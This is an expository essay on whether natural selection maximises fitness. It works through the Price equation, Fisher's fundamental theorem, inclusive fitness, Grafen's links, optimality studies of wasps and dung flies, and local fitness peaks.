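# Does natural selection optimise toward a goal, and what does trial and error in a population explain?

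## How selection works, and what it would mean for it to optimise

Natural selection is change in a population that happens because some heritable variants leave more copies than others. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace discovered it independently and published in 1858, and Darwin made it the centre of *On the Origin of Species* a year later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* repeats one of Darwin's examples. Wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey, starve less often and raise more cubs, and the cubs tend to have long legs too. Over many generations long legs become common, although no breeder selects for them and no wolf intends the result.

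Repeated often enough, the same process can turn a light-sensitive patch of skin into an eye. Such results look designed, so many biologists describe selection as maximising something, usually fitness. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, Birch (2016) found this assumption stated outright in standard textbooks of evolutionary ecology, but also found that most population geneticists, who study how gene frequencies change, doubt that anyone could justify it. The two groups may not be arguing about the same claim, since "maximises" can mean several things. Telling these meanings apart requires first understanding how selection works.

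### Lewontin's conditions

The geneticist Richard Lewontin boiled the mechanism down to three conditions:

1. Members of a population differ in their traits.
2. Offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals.
3. Different variants leave different numbers of offspring, either immediately or in later generations.

Lewontin's conditions for evolution by natural selection changed over the years. The 1970 version required fitness itself to be heritable, while the 1978 and 1985 versions required only that traits be heritable. All three omit much that people associate with Darwin. Godfrey-Smith, in *Evolution and Natural Selection*, notes that the 1985 version includes neither genes nor a struggle for life, and does not require new variation to be random. Selection can still act on variation that is biased towards useful traits. Because the conditions require so little,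 people have tried to apply them beyond organisms, to immune cells and the spread of cultural habits.

Strictly, the three conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient, although Lewontin called them both. Suppose tall individuals have slightly more offspring than short ones, but the offspring of tall parents are slightly shorter than their parents. The two effects can cancel, so the population doesn't change even though all three conditions hold. The third condition also isn't necessary, because two variants can leave the same number of offspring while one breeds twice as fast, and the faster breeder will spread.

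Selection can also keep a population from changing. If each of two types does better when it is rare, the population settles at a stable mixture of the two. Darwin used his theory to explain why some plants keep two forms of flower generation after generation. So where change stops matters as much to a claim about optimisation as the direction of change.

### Fitness, and a worked example

Fitness is a variant's expected number of descendants, in the statistical sense of "expected". An organism with an even chance of leaving ten offspring or none has a fitness of five, however many it actually leaves. Absolute fitness is this expected number counted over one full life cycle. Relative fitness is absolute fitness divided by mean fitness, which is the population's average.

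Suppose a population has a thousand asexual organisms, half of type 1 and half of type 2. They all breed at the same moment and then die, and their offspring are exact copies. Type 1 has a fitness of 1.2 and type 2 a fitness of 1.0, so the 500 organisms of type 1 leave 600 offspring and the 500 of type 2 leave 500. Type 1 now makes up 600 out of 1,100, or 54.5%, and mean fitness has risen from 1.100 to 1.109. After ten generations, type 1 makes up 86% of the population and mean fitness is 1.172. Mean fitness continues to rise towards 1.2 but goes no further, because by then there is hardly any variation left for selection to act on.

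No organism in this story is any better than its ancestors. Mean fitness rose because the mixture changed.

Whether mean fitness rises depends on how fitness is measured. A population that grows by a tenth or more every generation soon runs out of room. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026) points out that crowding regulates all biological populations. High absolute fitness raises density, which then lowers absolute fitness. If the habitat holds only a thousand individuals, the absolute fitnesses in the first generation fall to about 1.09 and 0.91. Type 1 still goes from 50% to 54.5%, but mean absolute fitness is exactly 1 in both this generation and the next. Mean relative fitness can't rise either, because it is one by definition, as *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* observes. Mean fitness rises from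 1.100 to 1.109 only on a scale that gives each type a fixed score and ignores crowding. Anyone who claims that selection raises mean fitness in a population of steady size needs a scale of this sort, and should specify which.

The example also leaves out luck. Among a thousand organisms most accidents average out, but every new mutation starts in a single organism. Smith and colleagues give J. B. S. Haldane's classic result that a mutant with a small advantage s has a chance of about 2s of escaping early extinction. A new variant with a 1% advantage therefore has about one chance in fifty, and usually disappears even though it is the better type. Biologists call such accidental change drift.

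### The replicator equation

The arithmetic of the example follows a general rule. Write pᵢ for the share of type i, wᵢ for its fitness and w̄ for mean fitness. The share in the next generation is

pᵢ′ = pᵢ × wᵢ / w̄

and, if one subtracts pᵢ from both sides, the change in the share is

Δpᵢ = pᵢ × (wᵢ − w̄) / w̄

For type 1 that is 0.5 × 0.1 / 1.1, or 4.5 percentage points. When births and deaths go on all the time and generations overlap, the rule takes the form

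dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ × (wᵢ − w̄)

where fitness is now a rate of growth. This is the replicator equation. In words: a type's share grows in proportion to how far its fitness exceeds the average, and a type below the average shrinks.

In the equation, wᵢ need not be constant. *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (2026) derives a version in which a type's fitness is the sum of the effects that all the types in the population have on it, each weighted by the share of the type producing it. Fitness then changes whenever the mix of types changes, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. The equation still correctly predicts which type gains at each moment, but it no longer guarantees that average fitness rises.

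The replicator equation also assumes perfect copying, with no mutation or migration. Godfrey-Smith calls it an idealisation for almost any real population, including bacteria.

### The Price equation

A second equation drops the assumption of perfect copying. George Price published it in 1970 and generalised it in 1972. It splits the change in the average value of any measurable trait, such as height, into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else.

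The derivation is short, and the version here follows Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*. Let qᵢ be the share of type i among the parents and zᵢ its trait value. Let qᵢ′ be the share of the offspring generation that descends from parents of type i, whatever those offspring look like, and let zᵢ′ be their average trait value. By the definition of fitness, qᵢ′ = qᵢwᵢ / w̄. The change in the population's average is

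Δz̄ = Σ qᵢ′zᵢ′ − Σ qᵢzᵢ

Add Σ qᵢ′zᵢ, subtract it again, and regroup:

Δz̄ = Σ (qᵢ′ − qᵢ) zᵢ + Σ qᵢ′ (zᵢ′ − zᵢ)

In the left-hand sum the trait values stay as they were in the parents and only the shares change. The right-hand sum collects the differences between parents and their own offspring. Putting qᵢwᵢ / w̄ in place of qᵢ′ turns the left-hand sum into the covariance of fitness and trait (a measure of how far the two rise and fall together) divided by w̄, and the right-hand sum into an average weighted by fitness. Multiplying through by w̄ gives the usual form:

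w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

The covariance is the selection term and the average is the transmission term. A trait's average rises to the extent that its bearers outreproduce others, plus or minus any change in the trait between parent and offspring.

We can recover the two-type example by scoring type 1 as 1 and type 2 as 0, as *The Price equation program* (2018) describes. The average score is then type 1's share. The covariance is 0.05 and the transmission term is zero because copying is exact, so type 1's share rises by 0.05 / 1.1, the same 4.5 points as before.

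The equation also accounts for populations that meet Lewontin's conditions but do not change. Godfrey-Smith adapts a case from the philosopher Robert Brandon in which there are two large individuals (size 2) and two small ones (size 1). Suppose one large parent has two large offspring and the other has one small offspring, while one small parent has one small offspring and the other has none. Large parents have more offspring on average, so the selection term is +0.25. But one large parent had a small offspring, so the transmission term is −0.25. The two terms cancel, and the next generation again has two large and two small individuals.

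Most to the point here, one can let the trait be fitness itself. The covariance of a thing with itself is its variance, so

w̄ Δw̄ = Var(w) + E(w Δw)

Because a variance is never negative, selection could never lower mean fitness if offspring always had the same fitness as their parents. It would raise mean fitness whenever fitness varied. In the example, the variance is 0.01, and dividing it by the mean fitness of 1.1 gives the rise from 1.100 to 1.109. R. A. Fisher's "fundamental theorem", the main support for the view that selection maximises fitness, concerns a genetic refinement of this variance term. But offspring can differ in fitness from their parents, because sex breaks up a parent's combination of genes, and a variant that helped its carriers while it was rare may stop helping once everyone has it. When the transmission term is negative and larger in magnitude than the variance,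 mean fitness falls.

Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared Price's equation with a footballer's advice that to win you must score one goal more than your opponent, which is always true and never useful. Frank accepts that the equation is a tautology, but replies that much of mathematics consists of rewriting the same thing in a more revealing form. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, concedes that it predicts nothing by itself but values it as a definition of selection, and adds that a child learning football does need to be told how one wins. Both sides seem right about optimisation. The equation holds exactly whether mean fitness is falling or rising, so it cannot show that selection optimises anything. But it does show that any argument that mean fitness must rise has to include an argument about the transmission term.

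### Four senses of "maximises", and a stronger claim

Engineers and physicists often ask whether an organ is as good as it could be. *Optimization principles, revisited* (2026) uses human vision as its example of a system that could hardly do better, because it can register single photons. But the paper concedes that one cannot conclude that evolution favours photon counting without knowing its drawbacks for the animal as well as its benefits. An organ at its physical limit might waste energy. The dispute about selection concerns fitness, which depends on both the benefits and the drawbacks.

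The claim that selection maximises fitness is still ambiguous in two ways, which Birch uses in *Fitness maximization* to sort its possible versions. It may be about the direction in which selection moves a population or the point where the population comes to rest, and "fitness" may mean the population's mean fitness or each individual's own.

| | At rest | In change |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fitness | MAX-A: a population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if its mean fitness is at a maximum | MAX-B: away from equilibrium, selection reliably raises mean fitness |
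| Individual fitness | MAX-C: a population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if every organism has the feasible traits that maximise its own fitness | MAX-D: away from equilibrium, selection reliably moves the population towards that state |

The top row comes from a picture that the geneticist Sewall Wright drew in 1932. He imagined a landscape in which each location is a possible genetic make-up of the population and the height is its mean fitness, with selection pushing the population uphill. The bottom row reflects how behavioural ecologists tend to think. They treat an animal as if it were choosing the strategy that gives it the highest fitness, or the highest inclusive fitness, which also counts the effects of its actions on relatives, weighted by relatedness, but they do not suppose that it reasons. Some theorists would not call MAX-B a maximisation principle at all, because it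 implies a direction but no particular outcome.

Birch argues that none of the four entails another. A population might reliably climb yet stop halfway up a slope, or populations might stay at any peak they reached while selection was poor at getting them there. Sickle-cell anaemia shows the difference between mean and individual fitness. One copy of the sickle-cell version of a gene protects against malaria, and two copies cause the anaemia. Suppose fitness is 0.9 for people with no copy of this version, 1.0 for those with one and 0.2 for those with two (the figures are invented, but the pattern is real). With random mating, the sickle-cell version settles at 11% of all copies of the gene. Mean fitness is then 0.911, the highest that any mixture of the two versions can produce. Yet most individuals are below the maximum fitness of 1.0, since nearly four in five have no protection and about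 one in eighty has the anaemia.

In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a state in which every individual does the best it can given what the others do. Birch notes that mean fitness at such a point is rarely at its maximum and is sometimes at its minimum.

All four claims are true in the two-type example. Mean fitness rises every generation and levels off at its highest possible value, when everyone is of the better type. This agreement may be why the claims are so easy to confuse. It depends on the example's assumptions of fixed fitnesses, exact copying and no sex.

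Each of the four, if true, would give selection an objective, meaning a quantity that the process raises or maximises from a wide range of starting points. Calling selection goal-directed is a stronger claim. A goal-directed system reaches the same end from many starting points and also corrects for disturbances on the way, like a thermostat that brings a room back to 20 degrees after someone opens a window. The two-type population seems at first to do both. Type 1 takes over whether it starts at 1% or 90%, and if a flood cuts it from 80% to 30%, it climbs again. But a marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom after a push, and few people would say it has a goal. Philosophers have proposed tests for distinguishing marbles from thermostats, and these tests matter most to those who hold that organisms have goals and selection has none. Two features of the example count against the stronger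 claim. If the flood kills every type 1 organism, nothing in the process brings the type back. And if the climate changes so that type 2 leaves 1.3 offspring, the population moves toward all type 2 as steadily as it had moved toward all type 1. Godfrey-Smith reads both Darwin's and Lewontin's summaries as making short-term, local advantage the driver of change, without foresight.

### Local and global

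Much of the disagreement depends on what "local" means. Those who deny that selection optimises often say that it produces only local survivorship, meaning that a variant outreproduces its current rivals in the current environment. They think optimising would require global fitness, a high rank on a single scale that covers every possible variant, regardless of its current rivals. Local survivorship and global fitness differ in four separate ways.

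- The nearest peak against the highest: a population that moves only uphill stops on top of whichever hill it happened to start on, even if a taller one stands across the valley.
- Present rivals against all rivals: relative fitness is a property of two genotypes in one environment, as Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, define it for microbes, so a type can win every contest it enters without earning a place on a scale that includes rivals it never met.
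- The gene's or individual's gain against the population's: a variant spreads if its present bearers do better than the non-bearers around them, even when its spread leaves the whole population with a lower average.
- Success now against success later: the variant with the most offspring next year may belong to the lineage that dies out first, like a plant whose seeds all germinate at once and then meet a drought.

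Selection can fall short of optimisation in several ways, and an argument that answers one of these objections can leave the others unanswered. Some are also more damaging than others. If a population is stuck on a low fitness peak, a defender of optimisation can accept that selection found a maximum, only not the highest one. That defence is not available when the population's average fitness falls as the winning variant spreads.

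## The case that selection maximises fitness

Biologists who say that selection maximises fitness mean that selection by itself always pushes fitness upward, whatever else pushes it down, and that it therefore produces organisms that look designed to maximise their fitness. R. A. Fisher gave this view its mathematics in 1930, and those who followed him include, chiefly, W. D. Hamilton, Alan Grafen and Andy Gardner. They know that a population's average fitness can still fall while the winning variant spreads, and Fisher later constructed such a case himself.

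The words "look as if" matter because an organism can have a purpose without fulfilling it perfectly. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, illustrates this with the theologian William Paley's example of a broken watch, which is still plainly for telling the time.

### Fisher's fundamental theorem

Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection" states that a population's fitness increases at a rate equal to its genetic variance in fitness. Since a variance is never negative, the theorem seems to imply that fitness can only go up. *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear* (Price, 1972) reports that Fisher compared this result to the second law of thermodynamics, but that how he had derived it and exactly what he meant by it had long been a mystery.

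"Genetic variance" here means additive genetic variance. Fisher defined the average effect of a version of a gene as, roughly, the average change in fitness from giving a random individual one more copy of it. Adding up the average effects of all the genes an individual carries gives the part of its fitness that can be predicted from its genes one by one, ignoring how they combine. The additive genetic variance is the variance of that sum across the population. In the sickle-cell example, it is zero once the population has settled, although people still differ a great deal in fitness. One more copy of the sickle-cell version protects some people and makes others ill, and these effects cancel on average.

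When generations don't overlap, the theorem takes the form

Fisher's part of the change in mean fitness = additive genetic variance in fitness / mean fitness

Members of the two-type population copy themselves exactly, so all the variance in fitness is additive and Fisher's part is the whole 0.009 rise in mean fitness. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) proves more generally that, for asexual types with constant fitnesses and no mutation, the change in mean fitness equals the variance in fitness divided by the mean.

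For decades most readers thought the theorem described the whole change in mean fitness in every population. Birch lists some conditions under which mean fitness reliably rises: one gene is involved, mating is random, the types differ only in survival, and their fitnesses don't depend on how common they are. If any of these conditions is relaxed, mean fitness may not rise. According to Gardner, biologists first accepted the theorem uncritically, then abandoned both it and the idea that selection maximises anything when simple models showed mean fitness falling.

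Price's paper rescued the mathematics. On his reading, the theorem gives only the change in mean fitness that would have occurred if every gene had kept its original average effect. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, shows how little algebra this takes. Write pᵢ for the frequency of gene i and bᵢ for its average effect. Mean fitness is then the sum of the products bᵢpᵢ (plus a constant, which one can treat as one more term), and

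Δw̄ = Σ bᵢ Δpᵢ + Σ pᵢ′ Δbᵢ

Fisher's theorem covers the first sum, in which the frequencies change and the effects stay fixed. The second sum contains everything that alters the effects. Fisher called this deterioration of the environment, using "environment" very broadly.

### A population that gets worse by selection

A prisoner's dilemma shows how much depends on the second sum. Suppose asexual organisms meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each has 3 offspring. If both defect, each has 1. If only one defects, the defector has 5 and the cooperator has none. The population starts with 90% cooperators.

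A cooperator has 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 offspring on average, and a defector has 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. Defectors therefore spread, which makes every organism more likely to meet one.

| | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cooperators | 90% | 84.1% |
| Fitness of a cooperator | 2.70 | 2.52 |
| Fitness of a defector | 4.60 | 4.36 |
| Mean fitness | 2.89 | 2.82 |

Fisher's part is the change in mean fitness when the fitnesses stay at 2.7 and 4.6 and only the shares change. Mean fitness would then rise from 2.89 to 3.002, a gain of 0.112, which is again the variance (0.325) divided by the mean (2.89). When the fitnesses drop to their new values, mean fitness falls from 3.002 to 2.815, a loss of 0.187. The theorem holds exactly, even though mean fitness falls by 0.075 overall.

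Mean fitness keeps falling. After four generations defectors are in the majority and it is 2.21. In the end everyone defects and mean fitness is 1, the lowest that any mixture of the two types can produce. Van Cleve (2023) confirms in *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* that defection is the stable strategy whenever payoffs have this order, meaning a rare cooperator can't invade a population of defectors.

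### Is Fisher's part the part due to selection?

Gardner discusses a similar case, in which selfishness spreads and everyone suffers, and sees no problem for Fisher. We correctly predict that selfishness will increase if we imagine each individual trying to maximise its own fitness, but we predict the opposite if we imagine the population trying to maximise its mean fitness. He thinks the geneticists of the 1960s refuted only the idea that adaptation works for the good of the species. He values Fisher's part because it leaves out everything except selection, and so shows what adaptation is for.

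Birch and the population geneticist Warren Ewens deny that it isolates the effect of selection at all. Selection changes gene frequencies, and those frequencies often determine the genes' average effects. In the dilemma, the whole loss of 0.187 happened because selection had made defectors more common, as there was no mutation or change of climate. There seems to be little reason, then, to attribute the 0.112 to selection and the rest to the environment.

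The philosopher Samir Okasha has suggested a repair, which is to interpret Fisher's part as the change due to selection acting in a constant environment. This works only if "environment" includes how common each combination of genes is. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* uses the word this way, and counts even the interactions between an individual's own genes as environmental. That sounds odd for an organism, but less so for a single gene, because the other genes it occurs with are part of its surroundings.

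Birch replies that this repair makes the claim trivial. Where fitness depends on the mix of types, selection changes the environment by changing the mix, so it can't act in a constant one. Saying that selection would raise mean fitness if the environment stayed constant then amounts to saying that it raises mean fitness in the cases where it raises mean fitness. Birch prefers Ewens's reading, on which the part of the change in mean fitness that Fisher's theorem describes is just the part we can calculate without knowing who mates with whom.

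Fisher had seen that his theorem might mislead people. Ten pages after stating it he gave an equation for the whole change, which Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, revives:

dM/dt = W − D − M/C

M is mean fitness, measured as births minus deaths. W is the additive genetic variance, D is the rate at which the environment deteriorates, and M/C represents crowding, where C is a constant. If a population's size holds steady, M is zero and stays zero, so W must equal D. Selection then improves the population exactly as fast as its environment deteriorates. According to *Defining fitness in an uncertain world*, a species' net improvement should likewise be about zero on average.

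Grafen complains that those who reject Fisher's way of isolating selection offer no alternative, but he also finds a gap in Fisher's approach. In Grafen's model, fitness depends on how close a trait is to some best value. Once the population's average reaches that value, the additive variance in fitness is zero, and so is the change in mean fitness that Fisher attributes to selection. Yet selection still raises mean fitness by removing the extremes on both sides. Grafen concludes that Fisher's theorem covers only selection that shifts a trait in one direction.

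Frank sees no prospect of agreement between the two camps and recommends understanding both. He compares Fisher's procedure to isolating gravity from the path of a falling body. Gravity speeds up a parachutist and the speed creates drag, but we still say that gravity pulls downward. The comparison is limited because the parachutist still comes down, whereas in the dilemma the side effects of selection lower fitness by more than selection directly raises it, so fitness declines in every generation.

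Birch seems right to reject MAX-B, the claim that selection reliably raises mean fitness. This doesn't refute Gardner's claim, which is about what individuals look designed to do and doesn't require mean fitness to rise. But Fisher's theorem supports that claim less than Gardner suggests. The replicator equation already implies that types with above-average fitness will spread. Concluding that individuals will be well designed requires a further argument about what this spread eventually produces.

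### Inclusive fitness and Hamilton's rule

The case also requires the right measure of fitness. Van Cleve notes that Hamilton relied on Fisher's idea of selection as an optimising force when he proposed in 1964 that the quantity maximised is inclusive fitness. Relatives share genes, so a gene can spread by benefiting its carrier's relatives.

Gardner derives Hamilton's rule by splitting the association between a gene and its bearer's fitness in two. The gene affects its bearer directly, at a cost C. Its bearer's social partners may also carry it, and when they do they give the bearer a benefit B. Relatedness, r, measures how strongly the partners' genes predict each other. Altogether the association is rB − C, so helping spreads if

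rB > C

An act that leaves the helper with one fewer offspring and the recipient with three more will spread if their relatedness, r, is above one third. It will therefore spread if the recipients are full siblings, with a relatedness of one half, but not if they are first cousins, with a relatedness of one eighth.

The outcome of the prisoner's dilemma reverses in the same way. Suppose an organism meets a copy of its own type half the time, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. With 90% cooperators as before, a cooperator averages 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2.7 = 2.85 offspring, and a defector 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4.6 = 2.80. Cooperators now spread until no defectors are left, and mean fitness rises to 3.

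Yet any cooperator would have more offspring if it defected against the same partner (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). Cooperators do better because they meet more cooperators, even though cooperating itself reduces their number of offspring. So we can't describe them as designed to maximise their own reproduction. Gardner therefore follows Hamilton and uses a different measure, inclusive fitness. This is an individual's own reproduction, minus whatever others' actions contributed to it, plus the effects of its own actions on others' reproduction, each weighted by relatedness. It depends only on what the individual does, so it can sensibly serve as the individual's goal. Fisher's theorem holds for this measure too, with the genetic variance in inclusive fitness on the right-hand side. But the theorem still describes only part of the change, and Birch's objection to that part applies here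 too.

### Grafen's links

Since 1999 Grafen has been trying to connect gene frequencies with optimal behaviour in a project called Formal Darwinism. He takes the Price equation from genetics and the optimisation programme from economics. An optimisation programme consists of a set of options and a quantity to maximise. For an organism, the options are the traits it could feasibly have, and the quantity is its expected fitness relative to the average.

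Two further terms connect the halves. There is *scope for selection* if individuals differ in fitness, so that some possible gene could change in frequency, whether or not any real gene does. There is *potential for positive selection* if some feasible trait would spread if it were present. Grafen then proves four links:

1. If every individual has an optimal trait, there is neither scope nor potential.
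2. If all individuals fall short of the optimum equally, there is potential but no scope.
3. If individuals differ in how well they do, there is scope, and each gene's frequency changes by its covariance with relative fitness.
4. If there is neither scope nor potential, every individual has an optimal trait.

The proofs assume that there is no mutation, that reproduction passes on genes fairly and that all individuals face the same problem. They also assume that an individual's fitness doesn't depend on how common its trait is. The original 2002 proofs also excluded social behaviour, but Grafen added it in 2006 by using inclusive fitness.

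Birch accepts the proofs but doubts that they connect optimal behaviour to the points where evolution stops. In the sickle-cell case, the population has stopped at a stable mixture. But people still differ in fitness, so there is scope for selection, and there is also potential for selection because a gene that protected against malaria without causing anaemia would spread.

A population can also have neither scope nor potential without being at a stable resting point. This happens if everyone carries exactly one copy of the sickle-cell version, so that everyone is protected and nobody has the anaemia. One round of random mating then leaves a quarter of the children without protection and another quarter with anaemia. With the fitnesses used earlier, mean fitness drops from 1.0 to 0.775. The absence of both scope and potential is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a stable resting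 point. Grafen himself points out such cases and concedes that they may cast doubt on the value of the links.

Links 2 and 3 concern populations that are still changing. They don't establish that the changes accumulate, because they also hold when variants replace one another in a cycle.

A more promising defence allows new mutations. Peter Hammerstein compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before it reaches the terminus. The sickle-cell mixture would be one of those stops. Van Cleve describes how such a population moves on when a new version of the gene appears that gives full protection, both in two copies and alongside either of the old versions. The new version spreads and replaces both. Ilan Eshel, Marcus Feldman and others proved for a range of models that the equilibria that resist every such invasion are those at which individuals play an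 evolutionarily stable strategy.

This is probably the best general argument for MAX-C, the claim that populations settle where each individual has the best trait available to it. It assumes that the right mutations occur and that the environment stays the same until they do, which theory alone can't establish. The end state may also be bad for everyone. In the prisoner's dilemma with random partners, the whole population ends up defecting.

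### Wasps and dung flies

Most biologists who use optimality models work out the best trait for an animal in given circumstances and then check whether real animals have it, without waiting for a theorem showing that selection maximises fitness. They assume that they can usually ignore the genetic details and still get the right answer, an assumption Grafen named the "phenotypic gambit".

Hamilton provided a famous example in 1967. Some parasitic wasps lay their eggs in the body of another insect, and their offspring mate with each other as soon as they emerge. The mated daughters then fly away, while the sons stay behind and die. Suppose n females each lay the same number of eggs in one place. If the others put a share y of their eggs into sons and one female puts in x, her genetic return is proportional to

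(1 − x) + x / (x + (n − 1)y) × [(1 − x) + (n − 1)(1 − y)]

The first term counts her daughters. The second is her sons' share of the matings, multiplied by the number of daughters available to mate with. At the stable value of y, no female gains by doing anything different. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero at x = y gives

y = (n − 1) / 2n

With two females a quarter of the eggs should be sons, with four 37.5%, with ten 45%, and with very many a half. For a lone female the formula gives zero, which in practice means just enough sons to fertilise their sisters. (Wasps have an unusual genetic system, and allowing for it lowers the prediction for two females to about 21%.)

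John Werren tested the idea in 1980 on the wasp *Nasonia vitripennis*. About 9% of a lone female's offspring were sons. He also studied females that laid in a host where another wasp had already laid. Such a female should produce mostly sons if she adds only a few eggs, because her sons can mate with the first wasp's many daughters. The females did roughly this. In other experiments, the proportion of sons rose towards a half as more females laid together.

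The wasps are good evidence for individual maximisation but not for collective maximisation. If ten females each made 9% of their eggs sons, they would send out 91 daughters per hundred eggs. At the 45% that Hamilton's model predicts, they send out 55. The model succeeds because each female does the best she can against the others, even though this reduces the number of daughters they produce together.

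In the 1970s, Geoffrey Parker compared the predicted and observed mating times of yellow dung flies. Males wait around fresh cowpats for females. A mating male displaces the sperm of earlier males, so he fertilises more eggs the longer he mates. But each extra minute adds fewer eggs than the last and delays his search for another female. Searching for a female and guarding her afterwards took a male about 156 minutes on average. Parker calculated that a male would fertilise the most eggs per minute by mating for 41 minutes, and the observed average was about 36 minutes.

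Gardner says that a clear mismatch between a model's prediction and an animal's behaviour usually means the biologist has missed something about the animal, and should add it to the model and test again. Parker and his colleagues later added the fact that large males displace sperm faster, and their revised model correctly predicted that large males mate for a shorter time.

### What the successes prove

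Gardner distinguishes weak adaptationism, the view that selection gives organisms apparent purposes, from strong adaptationism, the view that organisms are perfect. He thinks strong adaptationism is obviously false but useful as a method, because biologists have to know what a perfect animal would do in order to notice what a real one does. This is a fair defence of the method, but if biologists respond to each failure by revising the model, no failure will ever count against the assumption. The method's successes therefore can't count in the usual way as evidence that selection maximises fitness.

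Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober proposed a way to test adaptationism. Novick explains in *One Kind of Adaptationism* that a trait must meet two conditions to pass. It must be locally optimal, meaning the best of the traits the population could reach. A model that includes only selection must also predict the trait about as well as one that adds mutation, migration, drift and other evolutionary processes. If most traits above the molecular level pass, adaptationism is broadly true.

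Novick argues that even passing the test would prove less than it seems to. A species could be split into small, separate groups, one of which drifts by chance through a stage of low fitness to the foot of a higher fitness peak. Selection then takes that group to the top, and migrants carry the new trait to the other groups. A model that includes only selection would predict the final trait perfectly, even though the trait would not have evolved without the chance drift. The test also can't explain why a population never had a better variant for selection to favour. Biologists who think development limits what can evolve consider that question at least as important.

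Theory shows that selection maximises fitness only under special conditions, so Birch suggests using the successes to infer what happened in the past. If dung flies come close to the optimum, something like those conditions probably held in their past, and biologists can try to find out which. On this view, biologists have to establish fitness maximisation one trait at a time. The wasps and flies fit this well because both models concern simple quantities that can vary smoothly, in circumstances that many generations have faced.

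### Optimisation as finding rare designs

Selection also optimises in a looser sense that needs none of these theorems. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, describes natural selection as the first optimisation process ever to exist, though he does not mean this as praise. A gene with a 3% advantage in a population of 100,000 takes about 768 generations to spread to everyone, using the formula 2 ln(N)/s for population size N and advantage s. Genes that work only in combination spread even more slowly. Suppose gene B gives a 5% advantage, but only to carriers of gene A, and 1% of the population has A. B's average advantage is then 0.05%, and a new copy has about one chance in a thousand of spreading, so in practice B spreads only once A is common.

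In essays from the following year, Yudkowsky explained what he meant by optimisation. He ranks all possible outcomes from worst to best and takes the fraction that are at least as good as the one the process reached. The smaller the fraction, the stronger the optimisation. An outcome in the top millionth scores about 20 bits, because halving a million possibilities about 20 times leaves one. Almost no arrangement of the atoms in a butterfly can fly, feed and lay eggs, so a process that keeps producing butterflies scores very high.

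This captures how well selection makes organisms work, which the argument over mean fitness can obscure. A population can evolve to universal defection, lowering its mean fitness, while selection still maintains complex adaptations such as the defectors' eyes.

But the definition needs a ranking and doesn't specify where it comes from. For butterflies, we supply the ranking by counting flying and breeding as good. Yudkowsky writes of "evolutions" in the plural because fox evolution works against rabbit evolution, and a faster fox ranks high for one and low for the other. We also can't tell from an outcome's rarity which quantity a process is raising. In the prisoner's dilemma, selection takes a population with 90% cooperators to the one mixture with the lowest possible mean fitness, which is exactly as rare as the one with the highest.

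## The case that selection has no objective

In 1964 the statistician Patrick Moran published "On the Nonexistence of Adaptive Topographies", which describes a two-gene model in which mean fitness falls over time. Lewontin, Ewens and A. W. F. Edwards, a former student of Fisher's, came to share his doubts, and Birch later developed them into a general case against fitness maximisation. They hold that selection keeps whatever outreproduces its present rivals, and that this doesn't have to raise any single quantity. None of them denies that organisms are well adapted or that Fisher's theorem is true. Some of their evidence counts much more strongly against optimisation than the rest.

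### The nearest peak and the highest

A hypothetical population of asexual organisms starts out entirely as type ab, with a fitness of 1.0. Changing either gene alone, to give Ab or aB, lowers fitness to 0.9, but changing both, to give AB, raises it to 1.2. Lineages with only one of the mutations shrink by about a tenth each generation, so AB can appear only if the second mutation occurs in one of them before it dies out.

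How long that takes depends on population size. If each gene mutates once in a million births, a population of 100,000 contains only about one Ab and one aB at a time. An AB that survives early accidents should take some 1.6 million generations to appear, compared with about 160 in a population of a billion. Sex can make the trap worse. A rare AB nearly always mates with ab, and if the two genes are on different chromosomes, reproduction splits half of the AB combinations it would have passed on. The AB then leaves 0.6 copies of itself on average instead of 1.2, and its type dies out.

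Lewontin (1978), in *Adaptation*, suggests that rhinoceroses may be a real case. The Indian species has one horn and the African has two. Horns protect both against predators, but we need not suppose that one horn is better in India and two in Africa. The two populations probably started with slightly different patterns of development and climbed different fitness peaks. This should be normal on complicated fitness landscapes. *Evolution in the weak-mutation limit*, which models populations in which mutations are rare, concludes that they are likely to end at a local peak rather than the highest one.

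This is the mildest of the objections, since MAX-A and MAX-B both still hold if "maximum" means a local one. MAX-C also holds, unless we count AB among the feasible traits. *Wright's Adaptive Landscape, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem*, a chapter on the history of the idea, adds that even when a population climbs, it doesn't usually take the steepest route, so comparing selection to goal-directed choice is misleading.

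Artem Kaznatcheev, a computer scientist, has raised a stranger problem, which is that a population may never reach even the nearest peak. Take three genes, each with versions 0 and 1, and let fitness increase in the order

000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100

Each genotype differs from the one before in a single gene, so a population can climb through all eight. The peak at 100 is one mutation from the start, but 001 is also an improvement, and if that mutation happens first, the population may take all seven steps to reach the peak. The same construction with n genes gives a climb of 2ⁿ − 1 steps, which is over a million for 20 genes.

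How long a climb can take depends on how the genes interact. If each gene has a best version regardless of the others, a climb among 20 genes takes at most 20 steps. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (Kaznatcheev and Volgering, 2026) reports an earlier result for genes that interact in pairs. If lines drawn between the interacting pairs never form a loop, the longest climb among n genes is n(n + 1)/2 steps, or 210 for 20 genes. The paper also notes that some landscapes with very long paths are easy for a climber that always takes the steepest step.

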